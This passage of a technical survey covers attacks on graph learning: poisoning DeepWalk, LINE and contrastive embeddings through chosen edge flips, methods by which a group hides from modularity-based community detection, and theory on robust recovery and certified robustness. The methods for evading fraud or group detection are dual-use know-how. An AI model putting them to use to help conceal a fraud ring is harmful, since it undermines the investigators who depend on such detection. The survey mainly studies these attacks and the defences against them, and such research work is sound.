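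Sun and colleagues reached the same kind of goal by a different route. They let every entry of $A$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the graph into a weighted one, and followed a gradient after all. The attacker's objective is a similarity score, such as the product of two nodes' vectors. Its gradient goes through a chain: the score depends on the vectors $X$, the vectors on the factorised matrix (call it $Z$ here, with $Z \approx XY^{\top}$), and $Z$ on $A$. The middle step is the hard one, because the vectors are the result of an optimisation. At its solution the row for node $i$ must satisfy

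$$\sum_{j} (Z_{ij} - x_i \cdot y_j)\, y_j = 0,$$

summed over the nonzero entries of the row. Differentiating this condition, with the context vectors held fixed, gives

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial Z_{ij}} = \left( \sum_{j'} y_{j'} y_{j'}^{\top} \right)^{-1} y_j.$$

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016) had used the same device against recommender systems, which factorise a table of users' ratings.

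After enough small steps, the attacker has to turn the weights back into edges by rounding them to 0 or 1. To add edges, Sun and colleagues chose the node pairs without an edge whose weights had come closest to 1. To delete edges, they chose the existing edges whose weights had come closest to 0. They rounded once, at the end. Rounding every few steps would have lost less accuracy but needed more iterations.

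Sun and colleagues simplified the calculation by treating the degrees and the total number of edges as constants, although every flip changes them. In the example of adding 1–6, the degree term accounts for 0.158 of the predicted drop of 0.356, or 44%. For LINE, the last factor in the chain rule is $\partial Z_{ij}/\partial A_{ij} = 1/A_{ij}$, which is infinite where there is no edge, so the formula alone can't rank additions. The method's advantages are that it handles any objective that can be written in terms of the vectors and that it keeps the logarithm.

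### Gradients from contrastive learning

Node labels make the attacker's problem easier. *VIKING* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2021) starts from the same two-level problem but replaces the embedding with a count. It scores each edge flip by how much the flip lowers the share of a node's neighbours that have the node's own label, since random-walk methods rely on neighbours being alike. If the attacker knows only a tenth of the labels, a classifier trained on DeepWalk vectors predicts the rest. Without any labels, the approach needs another node property instead.

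Contrastive graph learning, a newer family of unsupervised methods, supplies a usable gradient with no labels at all. The training makes two randomly altered copies of the graph, for instance by dropping some edges and blanking some features, and a graph neural network computes a vector for every node in both copies. The loss is low when the two vectors of the same node are similar and those of different nodes are not. If $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are node $i$'s vectors in the two copies, $\beta$ is a similarity such as the cosine and $\tau$ a constant, then node $i$ contributes

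$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\beta(a_i, a'_i)/\tau}}{e^{\beta(a_i, a'_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} \left( e^{\beta(a_i, a_j)/\tau} + e^{\beta(a_i, a'_j)/\tau} \right)}.$$

In effect, each node serves as its own label across the two copies. The network multiplies the features by a matrix made from $A$ and uses no random walks, so the loss is directly differentiable with respect to every entry of $A$.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, used this derivative to raise the loss. The random alterations can include steps with no derivative, so they propagated the gradient back only as far as the two altered copies and computed one gradient for each. If an edge survives in the first copy but not in the second, it gets a large negative gradient in one and a large positive gradient in the other, because training pulls the copies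 together. This difference comes purely from the random alteration, and adding the two gradients cancels most of it. When an edge matters for other reasons, its gradients tend to have the same sign in both copies, so adding them strengthens the result. Zhang and colleagues also summed over several random pairs of copies to reduce the influence of any single pair.

The attack then flips the pair whose summed gradient is largest in magnitude, considering only existing edges with a negative gradient and absent edges with a positive one. It bars that pair from being flipped back, retrains the network on the changed graph and repeats the process. The gradient treats the network's weights as fixed, which introduces no first-order error if training has converged, because here too the attacker and the owner share one loss. But a flip is a whole-unit change, so the gradient approximates its effect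 as crudely as it did for DeepWalk. Retraining after every flip keeps these errors from accumulating, but can't correct the error within one flip.

This attack takes a lot of time and memory, because a budget of 10% of Cora's edges requires 527 rounds of training and the gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes. Zhang and colleagues suggested flipping several edges per round, stopping the training early, or computing gradients only for the nodes that the attacker controls. *PEANUT* (2026) avoids the repeated training in a different setting, where the attacker can query the target model for its vectors. It needs only one query, and uses an eigenvector of the matrix of products between those vectors to connect newly injected nodes to the graph.

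The attacker's choice of which loss to differentiate affects how much damage the attack does. Zhang and colleagues trained a contrastive method called GCA on poisoned versions of Cora, with 10% of the edges flipped. A classifier using GCA's vectors reached an accuracy of 0.681 after their attack and 0.767 after flips chosen by Bojchevski and Günnemann's method. On DeepWalk, the model Bojchevski and Günnemann's method was built for, that method did slightly more damage, with an accuracy of 0.628 compared with 0.638 after Zhang and colleagues' attack.

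## Theory: how changed edges alter a modularity partition

A group hiding from Louvain or Leiden faces the same two-level problem as an attacker on DeepWalk, except that the algorithm outputs a partition instead of vectors. It is hard to predict which partition the owner will find on the changed graph, so most methods keep the old partition fixed and choose the edge flips that most worsen some score of it.

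### The four possible changes

For a fixed partition, modularity depends on very few numbers. It is $Q = W - X$, where $W = \sum_c L_c/m$, $X = \sum_c p_c^2$, and $p_c = d_c/2m$ is community $c$'s share of all edge ends.

An edge added between communities $a$ and $b$ raises $m$, $d_a$ and $d_b$ by 1 and leaves the number of inside edges alone, so

$$Q' = \frac{\sum_c L_c}{m+1} - \frac{\sum_c d_c^2 + 2d_a + 2d_b + 2}{4(m+1)^2}.$$

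An edge added inside $a$ also adds 1 to the inside edges and 2 to $d_a$. Deletions reverse the signs. Dropping terms of order $1/m^2$ gives the following changes. The last column has the exact values for the two triangles, whose modularity starts at 0.357.

| Change | Effect on $Q$, times $m$ | Usual sign | The sign holds if | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add between $a$ and $b$ | $2X - W - p_a - p_b$ | lower | $W + p_a + p_b > 2X$ | 0.250 |
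| Delete between $a$ and $b$ | $W + p_a + p_b - 2X$ | higher | $W + p_a + p_b > 2X$ | 0.500 |
| Add inside $a$ | $1 + 2X - W - 2p_a$ | higher | $1 + 2X > W + 2p_a$ | no free pair |
| Delete inside $a$ | $W + 2p_a - 1 - 2X$ | lower | $1 + 2X > W + 2p_a$ | 0.319 |

The condition for edges between communities holds whenever $Q$ exceeds $X$, as it usually does in a graph with many communities, but it can fail when one community holds most of the edges. The condition for inside edges holds for every community with $p_a$ below $X$, so a small group can reliably lower $Q$ by deleting its own inside edges. Deleting inside edges raises $Q$ if the community is large enough that $p_a$ exceeds $X + (1-W)/2$.

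Fionda and Pirrò (2016), in *From Community Detection to Community Deception*, derived the exact version of all four conditions. They also proved that the best addition joins the two communities with the highest total degree, provided that one of them contains a member of the hiding group. The best deletion is inside the lowest-degree community that contains a member. Which nodes the edge connects within those communities does not affect modularity, so any of the eight possible additions between the two triangles gives a modularity of 0.25.

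### A lower Q is not a broken community

Adding 1–6 lowers $Q$ from 0.357 to 0.25, but the two triangles are still the best partition, because the alternatives score even less. Whether a node changes group depends on a comparison between two partitions of the same graph. By the formula for a single Louvain move, node $i$ does better in community $b$ than in its own community $a$ when

$$k_{i,b} - k_{i,a} > \frac{k_i\,(d_b - d_a + k_i)}{2m},$$

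where $d_a$ includes $i$ itself. If $a$ and $b$ are about equally large, the right-hand side is roughly $k_i^2/2m$. That is about 0.002 for a node with six edges in a graph the size of Cora, so the node moves as soon as it has more edges to $b$ than to $a$. In a tiny graph the threshold is much higher. The next table concentrates the flips on node 1.

| Flips so far | $Q$ of {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} | $Q$ of {2,3}, {1,4,5,6} |
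|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 0.031 |
| Add 1–6 | 0.250 | 0.055 |
| Add 1–6 and 1–4 | 0.167 | 0.068 |
| Add 1–6, 1–4 and 1–5 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Add 1–6 and 1–4, remove 1–2 | 0.117 | 0.125 |

With all three additions, node 1 has three edges to the other triangle and two to its own, but it stays because the difference of 1 is below the threshold of 1.25. If a deletion replaces the third addition, node 1 has two edges to the other triangle and one to its own. The difference is still 1, but the threshold falls to 0.94, so the node moves. Louvain also finds the new partition if it visits the nodes in order from 1 to 6.

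The old partition scores higher in the last row (0.117) than in the row above it (0.100), although the group breaks only in the last row. The placement of the flips also matters, since adding 1–6 and 2–5 and removing 1–3 also gives the old partition a score of 0.117, but no node changes group.

A group can even disappear while $Q$ rises. Take a clique of ten nodes (all of them connected to each other) and two triangles, each joined to the clique by one edge. The best partition has three communities and a $Q$ of 0.200. Now add an edge between the triangles. The clique holds so many of the edges that the condition in the first table fails, and the $Q$ of the old partition rises to 0.208. Yet the best partition now puts the two triangles in one community, with a $Q$ of 0.215. Merging communities $a$ and $b$ changes modularity by

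$$\Delta Q = \frac{e_{ab}}{m} - \frac{d_a d_b}{2m^2},$$

where $e_{ab}$ is the number of edges between them. This is positive when $e_{ab} > d_a d_b/2m$, and here 1 is greater than 64/108. An attacker who only accepted flips that lower $Q$ would have missed this one.

### What the main recipes optimise

The simplest method is DICE, the random baseline described earlier, which requires no computation. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues introduced it in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016). The group chooses how to split its budget between deleting edges among its members and adding edges to outsiders. Modularity inspired both steps, and for a small group both usually lower it. Members need to know only who belongs to the group, so they can use DICE without seeing the rest of the network.

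Fionda and Pirrò's first algorithm is designed to lower $Q$. At each step it compares the best addition with the best deletion, makes whichever change lowers the old partition's modularity more, and picks the endpoints at random from those allowed. Magelinski, Bartulovic and Carley (2020), in *Measuring Node Contribution to Community Structure with Modularity Vitality*, removed nodes instead, ranking them by how much $Q$ changes when a node and all its edges are removed. On a large Twitter network this lowered modularity by 41%, but it removed 45% of the edges, far more than a hiding group could give up.

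Besides ignoring which nodes it connects, the modularity objective repeatedly selects the same two communities for new edges, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *REM*. Each added edge raises the total degrees of those communities, which makes them the best choice again. This wastes most of the budget if the goal is to obscure every community in a network.

Liu and colleagues proposed residual entropy instead. Suppose someone describes random edges by naming the node at one end. With an efficient code this takes on average

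$$H(G) = -\sum_i \frac{k_i}{2m}\log_2\frac{k_i}{2m}$$

bits. If both ends lie in the same known community, the description can leave out the community's name. Over all edges, the average saving is

$$R = \sum_c \frac{L_c}{m}\log_2\frac{2m}{d_c},$$

and the attack adds the edge that most lowers $R/H(G)$. For the two triangles, the ratio falls from 0.335 to 0.293 after adding 1–6 and to 0.296 after adding 1–4. All additions between the same two communities have the same effect on $R$, and $H(G)$ then favours endpoints with few edges, so this score, unlike modularity, does distinguish between nodes. To first order, $R$ falls most when the new edge joins the communities with the largest $L_c/d_c$, the ones whose edges stay inside most. An added edge lowers that ratio, so the next one tends to go elsewhere and the budget spreads over the graph. The method only adds edges.

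None of these scores considers whether the group can still function. On a well-known network of 34 karate club members, Fionda and Pirrò's modularity algorithm cut one member off from the rest of the group it was hiding. Their second objective, safeness, guards against this. For a member $u$ of a group $T$, let $r_u$ be the number of other members that $u$ can reach through members alone, $i_u$ its number of edges to members and $o_u$ its number of edges to outsiders. Then

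$$\sigma(u) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{r_u - i_u}{|T|-1} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{o_u}{k_u},$$

and the safeness of the group is the average over its members. The first term is high when a member reaches everyone with few direct ties, and the second when most of its edges lead outside.

The safeness and modularity algorithms can choose different first flips. For the triangle {1, 2, 3}, safeness starts at 0.056. Adding 1–6 raises it to 0.111, while removing 1–3 raises it to 0.25, because members 1 and 3 can still reach each other through member 2. The safeness algorithm therefore deletes 1–3, whereas the modularity algorithm would add an edge. After that deletion, the group is a chain that any further inside deletion would disconnect, so the safeness algorithm starts adding outside edges. Fionda and Pirrò proved that adding an outside edge raises safeness, deleting one lowers it, and deleting an inside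 edge raises it as long as the edge's two ends can still reach each other within the group. Adding an inside edge can raise safeness only if it reconnects separate parts of the group. Safeness does not use a partition, so the group does not need to know what the detector currently returns.

### Permanence and the proof behind NEURAL

Mittal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *Hide and Seek*, built their algorithm NEURAL on permanence, a measure of how firmly a node sits in its community:

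$$\text{Perm}(v) = \frac{I(v)}{E_{\max}(v)\,k_v} - \bigl(1 - c(v)\bigr).$$

$I(v)$ is the number of neighbours in the node's own community, $E_{\max}(v)$ is the largest number of neighbours it has in any one other community, and $c(v)$ is the share of pairs of its inside neighbours that have an edge between them. Node 3 of the two triangles has $I = 2$, $E_{\max} = 1$, $k = 3$ and $c = 1$, so its permanence is 2/3. (Nodes without outside neighbours need a separate rule, because the formula would divide by zero.) NEURAL chooses the flips that most reduce average permanence and considers only two kinds, outside additions and inside deletions. Mittal and colleagues justified this by going through all four:

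- An added outside edge raises $k_v$ and sometimes $E_{\max}$ and leaves $I$ and $c$ alone, so permanence always falls. It falls further if the edge goes to the community where $v$ already has most outside neighbours.
- A deleted outside edge does the reverse and never helps.
- A deleted inside edge lowers the first term, or leaves it unchanged if $v$ has no outside edges. It also lowers $c$ for any common neighbour of the two ends.
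- An added inside edge raises the first term or leaves it unchanged, but can move $c$ either way, so the result is uncertain.

Inside additions can thus help in some cases, but NEURAL leaves them out because they are not guaranteed to. The theorem that inside deletions always reduce permanence has a gap in its proof, which assumes that $c$ falls at the two endpoints, although it can rise. Suppose that all six nodes of the two triangles form a single community in a larger graph, and that nodes 3 and 4 each have one outside neighbour. Node 3 then has three inside neighbours, of which only one pair is connected, and a permanence of 3/4 − 2/3 = 0.083. Removing the bridge 3–4 raises this to 0.667, and the same happens at node 4. NEURAL would therefore reject the deletion that would split the community in two.

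Mittal and colleagues also set out to prove that the loss of permanence is monotone, meaning that more flips never reduce the total loss, and submodular, meaning that a flip adds no more loss to a set of flips than to any subset of it. If both properties hold, a standard theorem guarantees that a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best next flip, achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible total loss for the same budget. This guarantee would be valuable because checking every combination of flips is infeasible.

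Their proof wrongly computes the loss from a set of flips as the sum of the losses from the single flips, which would make greedy choice exactly optimal. Flips at the same node interact, and a later flip can cause a larger loss than an earlier one. Suppose that node 3 gets two new edges to a third community where it had no neighbours. The first lowers its permanence from 0.667 to 0.5, a loss of 0.167. The second also raises $E_{\max}$ to 2 and lowers permanence to 0.2, a loss of 0.3. Deletions can behave the same way. A node with one outside neighbour and four inside neighbours, none of them connected to each other, loses 0.05 with the first inside deletion and 0.083 with the second.

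The objective is therefore not submodular in general, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to NEURAL. Greedy choice may still work well in practice, but experiments would need to test this. Even a valid guarantee would cover only the permanence of the old partition, and the two triangles show that a score of the old partition can be a poor guide to what the detector returns.

### Many partitions score almost the same

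Modularity partitions can be unstable even without an attacker. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) considers a graph of $k$ sparsely connected groups with roughly equal total degrees. By the merging formula, combining two groups lowers modularity by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least $2^{k-1}$ ways to combine the groups, more than 500,000 for 20 groups, and the number grows faster than exponentially if all groups have edges to each other. Graphs with clearer modular structure have more partitions with nearly equal modularity.

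These partitions can differ even in their largest communities. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of a bacterium's metabolic network (482 nodes and 1,223 edges) and found that disagreement about the two largest communities accounted for almost half of the differences between partitions. Louvain's partitions varied much less than the full sample, with a standard deviation in average community density of 0.095 compared with 0.223. An analyst who reruns Louvain a few times and gets similar answers may therefore overestimate how well the graph determines the communities.

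Closing a small gap in $Q$ can take many edge flips. Suppose a graph with as many edges as Cora consists of 20 equal groups, two of which have no edges between them. Merging those two lowers $Q$ by only 0.005, but an attacker would have to add 45 edges between them before the merger raised $Q$. Multiplying a gap in $Q$ by $m$ roughly estimates the number of edges involved.

### Small groups merge by themselves

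One edge can be enough to make merging two small groups increase modularity. This is the resolution limit, which *Resolution limit in community detection* derived from the same merging rule. If two groups are joined by one edge, and each has $l$ inside edges and one edge to the rest of the graph, merging them increases modularity when $l$ is below about $\sqrt{m/2}$, however tightly knit they are. In a graph with Cora's 7,981 edges, this applies to two cliques of 11 nodes, but not to two cliques of 12. In a ring of 30 five-node cliques, with one edge between neighbours, the partition into single cliques has modularity 0.876 and the partition into pairs of cliques has 0.888. The limit rises for groups with more outside edges, up to $m/4$ inside edges in the extreme case.

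When two groups are small and the graph is large, the expected number of edges between them, $d_a d_b/2m$, falls below 1, so even a single edge is more than expected by chance. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, therefore describes modularity as extremely sensitive to individual connections.

A small ring in a large graph may therefore be hidden inside a bigger community before it flips any edges. If it isn't, adding one edge to another small group may be enough to merge them, as with the ten-node clique and the two triangles. Merging hides the ring in a larger community but doesn't split up its members. Most partitions with nearly equal modularity combine the same tight groups in different ways, so the members still share a label. An investigator who runs the detection again inside each community can often separate the merged groups, as with the paired cliques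 in the ring of cliques.

Raising the resolution for the whole graph is less reliable. Some versions of modularity multiply the expected term by an adjustable constant, and a higher value separates smaller groups. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) showed that a low value merges small groups and a high value splits large ones. When group sizes vary widely, no single value avoids both errors.

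Near-ties in modularity and the node order in Louvain can each make a community disappear even without edge flips. A fair test of an attack therefore compares runs on the attacked graph with repeated runs on the original graph.

### What is provably hard

Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that deciding whether a graph has a partition with $Q$ at least as high as a given value is NP-complete. They encoded a known hard problem, splitting $3k$ numbers into $k$ sets with equal sums, as a graph problem. Each graph has $k$ cliques of equal size and one extra node per number. Each extra node has edges to every clique, in proportion to its number. The best partition keeps every clique whole and assigns each extra node to one of them, and it reaches the given value exactly when the numbers can be split into $k$ sets with equal sums.

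The search remains hard even when limited to two communities, as *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard* (2013) notes in summarising later work by the same group. Approximating the maximum to within any constant factor is also NP-hard, according to *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018). These results concern the detector's task on worst-case graphs and don't protect a group trying to hide. Heuristics still do well because, as Good and colleagues explain, so many partitions score highly that it is easy to find one of them.

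Waniek and colleagues' hardness results concern making one person appear less central in a network and then recovering that person's influence over others. *Supplementary Materials for Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* proves that reducing someone's closeness centrality (based on average distance to everyone else) or betweenness centrality (based on how many shortest paths run through them) with a limited number of edge flips is NP-complete, and that recovering influence is NP-hard under two standard models of how influence spreads. Reducing the number of someone's connections is easy. The supplement also defines the problem of hiding a community from a given algorithm, but none of its four theorems covers that problem.

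Fionda and Pirrò call community hiding computationally hard because an optimal method would have to search all combinations of flips. This is a good reason to use a greedy method, but it doesn't prove that no faster optimal method exists. The difficulty depends on the detector and the budget. With a fast detector such as Louvain and a fixed number of flips, trying every combination takes polynomial time, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of flips grows. For a group of 20 nodes in Cora, about 56,000 single flips involve a member, which gives about 1.6 billion pairs. If the detector always finds the true maximum of $Q$, even checking whether one set of flips worked may require solving the problem that Brandes and colleagues proved hard.

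## Theory: what can be guaranteed when some edges are false

Proving that a detector finds the right groups despite false edges requires a graph whose groups are known. Most proofs use the stochastic block model, a random graph in which the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on which groups they belong to. In the simplest version, $n$ nodes form two equal groups. Two nodes share an edge with probability $a/n$ if they are in the same group and $b/n$ otherwise, with $a > b$. The mean degree is $d = (a+b)/2$.

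### The recovery threshold

When $a$ and $b$ are close, the groups leave too faint a trace to find. In a large graph, a detector can label more nodes correctly than guessing would if and only if

$$(a-b)^2 > 2(a+b).$$

No algorithm succeeds, however long it runs, unless the share of edges inside groups exceeds $\frac12 + \frac{1}{2\sqrt d}$, where $d$ is the mean degree. At Cora's mean degree of 5.7, that share is 71%. This limit is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Physicists conjectured it for this model in 2011 and mathematicians later proved it, as Moitra, Perry and Wein recount in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015).

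Just above the threshold, a successful method may label only 51% of the nodes correctly. When the signal is strong, the lowest achievable error is about $e^{-C/2}$, where $C = (\sqrt a - \sqrt b)^2$. Perfect recovery requires the mean degree to grow with $\log n$, because otherwise some nodes have no edges.

An attacker who knows the groups can push a graph below the threshold with DICE, which deletes edges within groups and adds edges between them. If the attacker deletes as many edges as they add, the result is another block model with the same mean degree and a smaller $a - b$. The number of deletions and additions needed to reach the threshold, as a share of all edges, is $\frac{a-b}{a+b} - \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$. The table applies this formula to two-group block models with the mean degrees of the benchmark graphs.

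| Mean degree | Share of edges inside groups at the threshold | Flips needed if 85% of edges are inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (as in Citeseer) | 77% | 17% of edges |
| 5.7 (as in Cora) | 71% | 28% of edges |
| 27.4 (as in PolBlogs) | 60% | 51% of edges |

No detector can withstand more flips than this, and a cleverer attacker may need fewer. The number falls to zero as a graph approaches the threshold, so any guarantee that holds up to the threshold must allow fewer flips the closer the graph is to it.

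### Changes that ought to help

Moitra and colleagues studied an adversary who may only add edges inside groups and delete edges between them, in any number. They proved that these changes can make detection impossible, even though they make the groups more distinct. For every mean degree above 1, there are block models above the threshold whose groups no algorithm can recover after such changes.

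Their adversary finds nodes with exactly two neighbours, both in the other group, and deletes both edges (subject to some technical conditions). Each deleted edge is misleading because it joins nodes from different groups, but the two-step path through the node correctly links two neighbours in the same group. Suppose 30% of edges run between groups. The ends of a two-step path then belong to the same group with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Once the paths that cross to the other group and back are gone, the probability for the remaining paths falls to $0.49/0.91 \approx 0.54$.

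Moitra and colleagues also showed that the damage is limited. If the signal exceeds the threshold by a constant factor, semidefinite programming (described below) still recovers the groups after any number of helpful changes. Algorithms that work down to the threshold depend on regularities of random graphs, such as predictable numbers of short paths, which real graphs may not have.

### A limited number of flips

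The algorithms that first reached the threshold count walks of about $\log n$ steps, and a small dense patch can dominate these counts. In a random graph with mean degree 3, a typical node is the start of about 59,000 ten-step walks that never turn straight back. If an attacker adds the 45 edges of a ten-node clique, each node in the clique is the start of more than 1.2 billion such walks.

Stephan and Massoulié (2018), in *Robustness of spectral methods for community detection*, replaced the walk counts with a matrix that has a 1 wherever two nodes are exactly $\ell$ steps apart and a 0 elsewhere. An added clique affects this matrix less because it creates many walks but few new pairs at a given distance. Their method works down to the threshold and runs in time at most about $n^{13/12}$. It tolerates changes that touch up to about $n^{\varepsilon}$ nodes, with $\varepsilon$ below 1/12,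 and they proved that this matrix cannot do much better. For a graph of a million nodes, $n^{1/12}$ is only about 3.

Semidefinite programming withstands far more. Give each node a label $x_i = \pm 1$ and score a labelling by

$$\sum_{i,j} \left(A_{ij} - \frac{d}{n}\right) x_i x_j,$$

which is nearly the modularity of two groups, with the same chance expectation for every pair. Maximising this score is NP-hard. The semidefinite version replaces each product $x_i x_j$ with the dot product of two unit vectors, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

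Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust recovery for stochastic block models*, explain why the solution is robust. One flip changes any candidate's score by at most 2, while the true groups score about $n(a-b)/2$. If every candidate scoring within $cn$ of the true groups resembles them, the attacker needs more than $cn/4$ flips to make an unrelated candidate win. The argument requires a signal a constant factor above the threshold, because closer to it, labellings unrelated to the true groups can score just as well, as with the near-ties in modularity. The method does better at high mean degree. *Semidefinite Programs on Sparse Random Graphs and their Application to Community Detection* (2015) considers the easier task of telling whether a graph has groups at all, and shows that a semidefinite test keeps its threshold if the number of changed edges grows more slowly than $n$.

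Ding and colleagues then closed the gap with a polynomial-time algorithm. For every $a$ and $b$ above the threshold, it beats guessing even if an adversary flips some constant share of the edges. The algorithm uses walks of a fixed length, so that each flip affects only a limited share of them, and compensates for the shorter walks with heavier optimisation.

Mohanty, Raghavendra and Wu (2024), in *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized*, extended this to any fixed number of groups with a simpler algorithm. It removes nodes of very high degree and builds a matrix from counts of short walks and the Bethe Hessian,

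$$H(t) = (D - I)t^2 - At + I,$$

where $D$ holds the degrees and $I$ is the identity matrix. On a clean graph, the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues point to the groups. False edges can add misleading eigenvectors concentrated on a few nodes, so the algorithm trims rows and columns until the remaining ones spread over the whole graph. Both theorems state only that the tolerated share is above zero and does not shrink as the graph grows. It could be 10% or one in a million.

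### Attackers who control whole nodes

A fraudster controls every edge of their fake accounts. In *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, Liu and Moitra (2022) let an adversary rewire all edges of a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the nodes and also make any number of helpful changes.

Many detectors improve a rough first partition by moving each node to the group that contains most of its neighbours. Liu and Moitra showed that an adversary can defeat this majority vote without changing the degrees of the corrupted nodes, by connecting all of their edges to random nodes in the opposite group. If $a = 60$ and $b = 40$, a node has on average 30 neighbours in its own group and 20 in the other. When the adversary controls a fifth of the nodes, these averages become 24 and 26 for an honest node. In denser graphs, the attack needs a smaller fraction of the nodes. With $a = 1{,}050$ and $b = 950$,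 5% is enough, even though the signal $C$ is slightly stronger (2.5 instead of 2.0).

The algorithm tests the labels of large sets of nodes together. Under correct labels, any large set of nodes has more edges to its own group and fewer to the other than the average density would give. A large mislabelled set shows the reverse, and corrupted nodes cannot mask this because the test also applies to sets that contain only uncorrupted nodes. A semidefinite program finds the smallest set of nodes whose removal lets the rest pass the test. The algorithm flips the labels of the removed nodes and repeats. The final error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, plus about $e^{-C/2}$, the error that would remain without an attack.

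The term in $\varepsilon$ allows every corrupted node to have the wrong label, so the theorem's guarantee covers only how honest users are grouped. If the corrupted nodes are a ring's own wallets, the theorem does not guarantee that the detector will find them.

The result also needs a strong signal. *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that works for signals down to the threshold. The share of corrupted nodes it tolerates depends on the distance to the threshold but not on the mean degree $d$. An adversary who controls a share $\mu$ of the nodes can replace about $\mu d n$ edges without giving any node a suspicious degree, whereas the basic semidefinite program tolerates only about $n\sqrt d$ flips. The algorithm searches for a large set of nodes and a labelling at the same time, and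 requires the labelling to score well on every nearly complete part of the set. One such part contains only uncorrupted nodes, so the labelling must fit them. The search uses sum-of-squares programs, a family of larger semidefinite programs that also encode products of the constraints.

Earlier guarantees weakened quickly with more than two groups. Ding, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms*, note that Liu and Moitra's algorithm requires a signal on the order of $k^{102}$ for $k$ groups. The signal cannot exceed the mean degree, so no real graph with ten groups could meet this requirement. The new algorithm requires a signal on the order of $k^2 \log k$, close to the threshold of $k^2$. It reaches the lowest possible error rate, about $e^{-C/k}$, as long as the share of corrupted nodes is no larger than that rate.

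### What is proved about DeepWalk

The matrix factorisation described earlier is only approximate for short vectors. Harker and Bhaskara (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for the DeepWalk Embedding on Block Models*, analysed the training directly, for vectors as short as one number per node. Their graphs have $K$ equal-sized groups and a mean degree that grows as a power of $n$.

The proof relies on starting with vectors so small that all dot products are close to zero. DeepWalk then assigns nearly the same probability to every context node, and each training step is almost a multiplication by a fixed matrix. Repeated multiplication amplifies the leading eigenvectors, which identify the groups in a block model. The analysed algorithm stops while the vectors are still small, once their overall length has grown from $n^{-2/3}$ by a factor of $n^{1/6}$. By then, most nodes of a group are close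 together and away from the other groups. Unlike the threshold theorems, the result does not specify how different the two edge probabilities must be.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics of DeepWalk Embeddings for Dynamic Network Change-Point Detection*, used a similar analysis to detect sudden changes in a sequence of graphs. Let $E$ be the difference between the co-occurrence counts from a finite number of walks and their expected values. Their bound has the form

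$$\left\lVert \sin\Theta \right\rVert = O\!\left( \frac{\lVert E \rVert}{\lambda_K - \lambda_{K+1}} \right).$$

Here $\Theta$ contains the angles between the $K$ leading directions of the two matrices, $\lVert E \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector, and the $\lambda$ are the random-walk eigenvalues from the earlier section. For the two triangles, the gap in the denominator is 0.962 for $K = 2$ but only 0.205 for $K = 1$. For $K = 4$ the gap is zero, so the bound is useless.

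The derivation equates the leading eigenvectors of the expected co-occurrence matrix with those of $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, but the two generally match only when all nodes have the same degree. With a window of 1, for example, the co-occurrence matrix is a multiple of $A$. On the two triangles, its leading eigenvector is 1.41 times as large at node 3 as at node 1, while the ratio for $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ is 1.22. For graphs with unequal degrees, the bound would have to use the gap of the co-occurrence matrix itself.

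Neither result covers flips chosen by an attacker. Harker and Bhaskara draw the graph at random, and Zhou and colleagues treat $E$ as sampling noise. The underlying inequality, which Stephan and Massoulié state with explicit constants, holds for any change to a symmetric matrix, but chosen flips can make $\lVert E \rVert$ much larger than random ones do. In a graph of Cora's size, 250 random flips rarely share a node and change the adjacency matrix by a norm of about 2, while adding all 253 edges of a new 23-node clique changes it by 22. A guarantee for DeepWalk would need a bound on how far a given number of chosen flips can move the co-occurrence matrix, and neither result provides one.

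### Randomised smoothing

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, made no assumptions about the graph or the detector. They asked only whether a chosen set of nodes ends up in one community, and answered it by a vote:

1. Make many noisy copies of the graph. In each copy, keep every pair of nodes as it is with probability $\beta$ and flip it otherwise. The default is $\beta = 0.7$ and 10,000 copies.
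2. Run the detector on each copy and record whether the chosen nodes share a community.
3. Take the majority answer.
4. From the vote count, compute a value $p$ that the true probability of this answer exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
5. From $p$ and $\beta$, compute how many flips cannot change the majority.

A single flip by the attacker changes the probability of any particular noisy copy by a factor of at most $\beta/(1-\beta) = 7/3$. Copies with the minority answer had a total probability of at most $1 - p$ before the attack, so afterward they have at most $\frac{7}{3}(1-p)$. The majority answer stays the same if this is below 1/2, which means $p > 0.786$. For $l$ flips, the factor is $(7/3)^l$.

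That bound is too pessimistic for several flips, because few copies change in probability by the full factor. Jia and colleagues effectively sort the copies by $j$, the number of attacked pairs that look the same in the copy as in the original graph. Each attacked pair matches with probability $\beta$ before the attack and $1 - \beta$ after it. In the worst case, the minority answers all fall on the copies with the smallest $j$, whose probability grows most. The certified size is the largest number of flips $l$ for which the minority stays below one half. They proved that for any larger number of flips, some detector with the same $p$ loses its clear majority, so a better certificate would have to use knowledge of the detector beyond $p$.

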